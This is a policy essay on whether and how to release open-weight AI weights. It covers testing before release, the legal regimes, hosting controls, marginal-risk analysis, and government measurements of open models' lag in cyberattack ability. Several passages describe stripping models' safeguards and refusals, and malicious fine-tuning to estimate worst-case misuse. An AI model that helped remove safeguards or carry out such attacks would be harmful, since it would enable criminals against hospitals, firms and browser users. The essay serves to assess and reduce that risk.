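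Hadley considers open-weight models among the most valuable developments in AI and expects the field's future to depend on them. But he wants any developer that plans to publish a leading model's weights to first try to remove its safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release at all. He also wants international standards for testing models before release, including separate tests for terrorist misuse, to be agreed within months.

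In July 2026 Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of this kind. OpenAI had come close a year earlier, when it trained harmful versions of gpt-oss and reported how capable they were. If Hadley is right that refusals can probably be removed from every model, the developer already knows the result of that part of the test, and the decision depends almost entirely on what counts as high capability. The test would still be useful for measuring what the stripped model can do, but it needs a capability threshold, which Hadley does not set.

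In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several tiers of release rather than a plain choice between open and closed. Developers would withhold the weights when there is a credible threat of misuse. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they argue that better technical safeguards, a better-prepared society and new standards could make open-weight models safer, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable later.

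In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what would have caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments could each contribute, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), an article in Harvard's news outlet, describes the paper as a warning that firms must act now.

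Dividing responsibility among three groups is useful because debates about open weights tend to cover only the developer's decision on release day. Websites that host the files and governments that could have required a test also make decisions, some of them long after release. The method is limited, however, because a scenario can show that a route to an attack is conceivable without showing that it is likely, and predictions about how a first attack will happen can't be tested until one does.

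### Rules on release

Neither the United States nor the European Union has an outright ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. In an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release and a classified process for measuring the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the order, the government can have access to certain models during the 30 days before release.

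The White House presented the resulting framework to the main American AI companies on August 4 but did not intend to publish it. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the framework excludes American open-weight models. According to unnamed people familiar with the plan, the White House is asking companies to submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. The companies and the White House may disagree about what that phrase means. Open-weight models could also face review if they later improve greatly.

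The rationale for the exemption is that if the best closed models are ahead, officials who test them will learn about a new capability before it reaches a model that anyone can download. But testing closed models tells them little about what a particular open-weight model can do, and a company can reverse the closed releases that the government reviews but not the open-weight releases that it exempts. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, yet argues that their developers should have the same duty as other developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

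The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must by law notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Protecting the model in this way serves little purpose once its weights are public.

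These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Some experts surveyed in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* saw this article as the earliest plausible way for a government to restrict a release, while others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace state action. The Commission could use this power to keep weights private before they are published, but if it acted afterwards, it could make the developer take down its own copy while other copies remained.

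*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies this loss of control as a significant gap in both the Act and its code of practice, because many standard security measures stop working once a model is openly distributed. The paper recommends that regulators evaluate and control specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. This approach would suit a model that is dangerous in just one subject, provided the developer can remove the dangerous capability.

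American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers of the most advanced models publish their safety policies, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law bans open weights. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model it covered if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

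An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises lawmakers to build the constitutional protections for speech into any licensing system.

### Control after publication

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still regulate the businesses that people use to find and run the model. The sites that host the files are the easiest to regulate. They can remove the original model and refuse to list versions with the safeguards removed, though this stops only casual users.

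Misuse of open-weight models is easier to control when companies run them for paying customers, because these companies can use the same system-level safeguards as any other provider. Most people can only afford to use the largest models through such companies. Truth on the Market says that firms providing access are often the best place to act, and Hadley wants them to investigate customers who make large-scale use of models stripped of their safeguards.

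Companies that host open-weight models are currently under little pressure to filter requests and answers. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent providers and found no mention of a mandatory filter on every request and answer, though some offered optional filters. Since several companies run the same models, a criminal can look for one without filters, so a voluntary standard would give little protection unless nearly all of them adopted it. Balston also recommended, in work published by RUSI, that Britain clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine. Clear powers could help the police get evidence from a provider, but would be less useful against a gang running a model on its own machines.

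Governments can also use their purchasing power. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an American approach that combines procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. A Reuters report from November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), adds that officials were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The government's own practice has been uneven, since one federal website used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to search proposed regulations. These measures mainly respond to fears of dependence on China and accusations that Chinese firms copied American models. They can change what respectable companies buy, but they don't affect fraudsters, who don't bid for federal contracts or disclose their suppliers.

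Export controls are poorly suited to open weights. American export law generally exempts published technology and software. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of some closed models, but it explicitly excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. If a future rule covered open models, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which an article in Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The same article points out that export controls do little to prevent misuse within the United States.

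Controls on computing power act earlier, when a model is being trained. Since November 19, 2026, a new Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rule also adds licence requirements for five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next model, but it has no effect on weights already published. It is also uncertain how strictly the United States will enforce such controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes robust enforcement and a transactional approach to China as contrasting possibilities,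 and says something in between is more likely.

### Releases from other countries

The greatest practical weakness of withholding weights is that a developer in another country can still publish its own. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the best recent models on cyber tasks. If the institutes had found the opposite, they could have warned defenders, but neither had the power to stop Moonshot, which published the weights later that month.

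The United States could pressure such companies through sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described as "on the table". Lawfare also reports discussion of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, though Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions. By October the government had not placed Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the main American list of foreign organisations facing export restrictions. Any of these steps would affect businesses that care about American law, but the files would remain available from other countries.

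Restraint by American developers alone might even make matters worse. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would redirect the world's users to Chinese models. These users include universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford to build their own models. Reuters noted that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were already Chinese. The argument is strongest when American and Chinese models are about equally capable. If an American laboratory has a model that no foreign developer can match, withholding it keeps others from getting that capability, at least until another developer catches up.

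China's own policy could change this. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) examines a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many listeners took as a commitment to keep publishing weights. In the same speech, Xi asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

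## The case for publishing weights

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter in his first post on X. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

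Accounts of who signed the letter differ because the list kept growing. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By August 3, Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 companies and organisations. The final list includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

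### Access for defenders

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the model, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Advocates of withholding weights base their case on the same facts, so the two sides disagree mainly about what those facts imply.

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. With an open-weight model, a hospital's security staff could test their own network without a provider's permission and without sending another company a list of its weaknesses. The signatories also deny that closed models, their term for models whose weights the developer does not release, are inherently safe. Intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone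 depends on a few providers, one failure affects many people at once.

This shows that defenders need access to strong models, but not that everyone should have the weights. A provider can give selected defenders early access to a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such gated releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little about weak infrastructure. But publishing weights doesn't repair infrastructure either. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, found that Mythos and other new models had sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair. As long as repairs lag, faster discovery could help attackers more than defenders, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

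Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on July 27. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the accelerated American programme for Covid vaccines. He opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

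### Marginal risk, step by step

Neither Amodei nor the signatories offered much evidence on whether openness favours attackers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such evidence would need to include, in a six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Email fraud is a good example to apply it to.

The analyst begins by identifying the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The description needs to be more specific than "AI-enabled fraud", such as a swindler with little technical skill using an open-weight model to write personalised emails that trick employees into sending money. An intelligence service would need a separate analysis because it can already afford good writers.

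The next step is to establish the existing risk without open models. Victims reported $20.877 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, attributes $3 billion of this to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier. IC3 also received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld calls that figure a floor, but it does not measure marginal risk, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without AI. Losses in 2025 are also a poor baseline, since open-weight models were already in wide use.

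The analyst then examines existing defences, such as spam filters and warnings about dangerous links. The analyst needs to know what share of fraudulent emails these defences stop, and whether that share falls when a model writes the text. Kapoor and colleagues found little analysis of this in the 2023 paper on fraud emails that they assessed.

In the framework, evidence of marginal risk itself comes only after this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study that could supply some of it. One group of participants saw three AI-written fraud emails and another saw three real ones, each alongside two harmless emails, and the researchers compared how suspicious the messages seemed. For ethical reasons, they did not try the emails on real targets. A study like this can measure how convincing a message looks, but not how many people would pay. It also can't settle the question about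 open weights unless it compares a swindler's results using an open model with what he could get from a hosted model before the provider banned him.

The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. They might use AI to detect the emails, or a bank might delay large first payments to an unfamiliar account, which would work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. An important assumption here is that writing is the main constraint on fraudsters. If their main difficulty is moving the stolen money, AI help with writing adds little risk.

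Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the gaps do not make those studies wrong, but do leave them insufficient to show increased risk. The gaps do not show that the risk is small, either.

In their own preliminary analyses, they rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent. People could adapt open models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop, and the researchers saw no feasible way to stop the models spreading.

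Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of software flaws is now dated. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, as Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A decision on release also needs to weigh the risk against the benefits and account for dangers that nobody has yet thought of, and the framework does neither.

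### Safety and context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the framework's authors, made a more radical argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a fraudulent email may just mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the user never shows the model. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing every such request.

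They see the same pattern in propaganda. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners, and that open and closed releases may therefore differ less in safety than people suppose.

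The argument fails for material that is dangerous in nearly every context. Hardly anyone has an honest need for complete instructions for making and spreading a virus that could cause a pandemic, so the developer can train the model to refuse everyone who asks for them. Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user does with it. They originally made another for non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think refusing to produce any nude images can be worthwhile. Whether a blanket refusal makes sense therefore depends on how much honest use it would prevent, which is close to none for pandemic instructions but an enormous amount for emails.

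Proponents of publishing weights argue that an attacker seeking help with biology would mostly ask ordinary laboratory questions, and that refusing them all would mean refusing to help with bioengineering at all. This is a serious problem for refusal training. But the model's knowledge is still a property of the model, and a model that knows little virology will also answer the innocent-looking questions badly.

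The argument that harm depends on context also supports publishing weights less than it first seems to, because the party that sees the most context is best placed to prevent harm. A provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a notable potential advantage of closed models. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but no host would be monitoring a criminal who runs the weights on his own machine.

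### The benefits claimed

The clearest benefit of open weights is privacy. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and never send patient records to the developer. But the largest models need such expensive equipment that a small clinic would probably have to rent it, and its data would then leave the building.

Publishing weights also makes customers less dependent on one supplier. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The government later revoked the controls, according to OODA Loop. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes businesses and governments hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". Customers who download a model's weights have that assurance for that model,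 but not for its successor.

Kapoor and colleagues consider weights essential to several kinds of safety research, including the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment after the provider has retired the model. Some research needs the training data too, which developers seldom publish. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that anyone tests a model properly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches they checked, and most met none.

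Open weights can increase competition because companies can build on a model without paying to train it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. But they warn that nobody has properly measured the economic benefits, and that open models are unlikely to make the chip market less concentrated. They also value the freedom to decide what a model should and shouldn't do, though this freedom also lets criminals remove the model's refusals. With a closed model, the developer makes these decisions for everyone.

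### Commercial interests

The letter's signatories have money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and that open models could become more important to it as the big laboratories design their own chips. Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, would welcome cheaper ones. OpenAI sells access to closed models, but Forlini suspects that it fears a government deciding which models companies may offer.

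Closed laboratories gain when customers have fewer free alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, according to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Academic work isn't entirely separate from these interests either, since employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, helped write the marginal-risk framework. The framework can still be useful to people who distrust those companies, because it sets out the evidence that each side would have to produce.

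### The next model

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that a small addition today is weak evidence about the next model, and a developer who misjudges that model can't withdraw its weights once they are published. The choice of baseline makes this worse. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, if each of ten models raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, the tenth looks as acceptable as the first, even though the total has risen by 63%.

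OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models when it released it. Wallace et al. (2026), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that their maliciously trained version of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models, and might be slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. They judged that the release would do limited net new harm. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes company policies that go further and allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

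Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as models and defences do, so they did not mean a low rating to be permanent. Their framework allows comparison with several baselines, and repeating the assessment for each model against a fixed baseline can answer the objection. Someone would have to do this before release, but Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish a model.

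Nathan Lambert defended open models after the Mythos announcement in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He estimates that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed laboratory's new capability, and calls this delay a blessing. He also guesses that a model the size of Mythos would need around 100 advanced chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which would keep it from most amateurs. He recalls that people raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both passed. He therefore wants researchers to measure specific dangerous abilities instead of treating all open models as a threat. But he concedes that cyberattacks may be a "red line" beyond which publishing a model becomes morally doubtful, and that image models crossed one long ago.

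Two false alarms about much weaker models offer little reassurance about the next model. The delay is a better argument, but it applies only to open models that trail closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but accepts that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood while those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. A developer who publishes the weights of the first model with some dangerous ability gives up the months in which others could study that ability in a hosted model, and Lambert's reply offers no reason to do so.

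## The case for preparing society for the spread of capabilities

New capabilities appear in the best hosted models months before they reach open-weight ones. People who want to withhold dangerous models and people who want to publish them both value this delay. Others think the delay matters more than the decision to publish. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever any single developer does, so they want governments, companies and hospitals to use the time to strengthen their defences. Whether this can work depends on the length of the delay, which several groups have now measured.

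### Why withholding only buys time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts much of the case for withholding weights. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try indefinitely to keep such models from spreading, a policy called nonproliferation after efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

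Toner bases her argument on two trends. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but reaching any fixed level of ability costs less as chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that took at least $4.6 million of computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can watch the most advanced projects by concentrating on a few enormous data centres, but if it wants nobody to have a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

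Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they depend on enriched uranium. Even so, enforcement has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an article from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more intrusive and less effective.

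Toner supports limited measures to lengthen the lag, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", including the current practice of keeping the most advanced new models private. She wants better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming, because early warning also gives defenders more time. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to what she supports. Her position is also close to that of UK AISI, which argues for withholding to give defenders time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to put effort and money.

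### Defences outside the model

Bernardi and colleagues describe misuse as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it to attempt harm, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Refusal training, filters and withheld weights act on the first two steps. The researchers call measures that act on the last three "adaptation", and divide them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

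Suppose a gang wants to use a model to attack a hospital's network. Avoidance means discouraging the attempt. If police forces cooperate across borders, the risk of arrest may persuade the gang not to try. Defence means making the attack less likely to succeed, for example by finding and repairing flaws in the hospital's software. Remedy means limiting the harm if the gang gets in anyway. Backup power and a rehearsed plan for restoring the computers let the hospital keep treating patients. None of these measures depends on which model the gang uses or whether the model's safeguards are intact.

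Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle in which society assesses a risk, picks a response, carries it out, measures the result and starts again. They call a society resilient if it can do this well, but they don't claim that their particular examples would work. Societies have often been slow to go through this cycle. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

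The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts defences by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Its examples come from dangers that existed before AI, and it found little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled attacks. Funding is also short. A company that secures its network pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its customers and suppliers, so it tends to spend too little. UK AISI has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data centres come to $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

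### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in computer security. It gave models 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest called for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best hosted models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a hosted model released five months before it.

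UK AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it. From both kinds of test, UK AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

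The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did badly on this test, so its low price here means little, but it was also far cheaper on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, at $0.28 per task against $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ.

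UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But the simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. A model that stalled may have lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The hosted models that GLM-5.2 matched predated Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded. In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would reproduce those jumps as quickly.

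### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 was an early test of this. UK AISI and CAISI examined it that month, before Moonshot published the weights. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models had done so in six and seven.

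K3 was even further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. It never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome in the test, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The top American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

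The institutes called these results preliminary. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the institutes did. They could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. The average number of steps is also a rough measure, because one hard step can stop a model that could have completed all the later ones.

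The technology news site TechInformed covered the assessment after the weights came out but still used the July figures. UK AISI had planned to test K3 again once the weights were public. The comparison it published on December 8 was of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, one of the best hosted models of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. In the first, the company has antivirus software on every machine and has disabled its weaker login methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack there in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that is effectively a tie. Neither model completed the hardest network. According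 to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), UK AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but the unmodified K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and a successful run cost about $42.

UK AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while the level of hacking ability that anyone can download has risen. K3's poor results in July were therefore a bad predictor of the next open-weight release, K3.1 Pro, which arrived less than four months later. Moonshot had tried to limit the new model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of attacking real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for K3. A version trained with the cyberattack material included solved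 90.5%.

### Other measures of the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted models in computer security and general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open-weight model of October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level in security that the best hosted models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the average lag in general ability was four months between January and May, up slightly from three months in Epoch's previous estimate.

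In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public hosted model first reached a given score to when open weights that matched it were published. He got 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI had put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks, so the choice of test can change the estimate by months.

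| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | General ability | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
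| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 175 days |

In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that open-weight models trailed the best hosted models further on long attacks than on short tasks. He suggested that this was because they lack some of the hosted models' general ability. K3.1 Pro's December results weaken that explanation, since they come from long attacks. Clark also argues that most AI policy assumes that a small number of companies can control who uses their models, and that publishing models like K3 undermines this assumption.

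All these measurements start when the public can first use a hosted model. Developers have often had the capability for some time by then, so they can help defenders start preparing before the measured lag begins by sharing their findings or giving defenders early access.

### What shortens the lag

The most ordinary way for capabilities to spread is through cheaper training. Bernardi and colleagues report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3 did. Efficiency has kept improving. Moonshot says K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of computing, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Export controls on chips can limit who trains the largest models, but they do much less to stop a given capability from spreading, because reaching it takes fewer chips every year.

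A developer can also copy part of a rival's work by asking the rival's hosted model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, saves the developer much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The Decoder says distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking compared with its strong general scores. This is plausible because a developer can learn only from the answers it receives, and hosted models often refuse to help with attacks. If the explanation is correct, a hosted model's filters also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models. But K3.1 Pro's results suggest that other kinds of training can close the gap quickly.

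Theft could reduce the lag to nothing or even put a capability in criminal hands before its developer releases it, because a thief doesn't have to wait until the model is in use, as someone copying it through its answers does. Leaks by people with legitimate access have a similar effect. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model appeared online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Toner adds a fourth possibility, that someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would give defenders no lag.

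### Which defences can be ready in time

A defence will be ready in time if building it takes no longer than the lag plus any warning before the hosted model's release. Suppose laboratory tests give three months' warning and the lag is six months, leaving nine months to prepare. A company that needs two months to change its payment rules will finish easily. A hospital group that needs three years to replace its old equipment will be exposed for 27 months. Withholding the weights for another six months would reduce that to 21 months, while replacing the equipment in two years instead of three would reduce it to 15.

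Even a software maker that repairs flaws quickly has a gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published but undelivered fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its maker could narrow the gap by delivering fixes sooner, which involves only one organisation and could probably be done in a few months.

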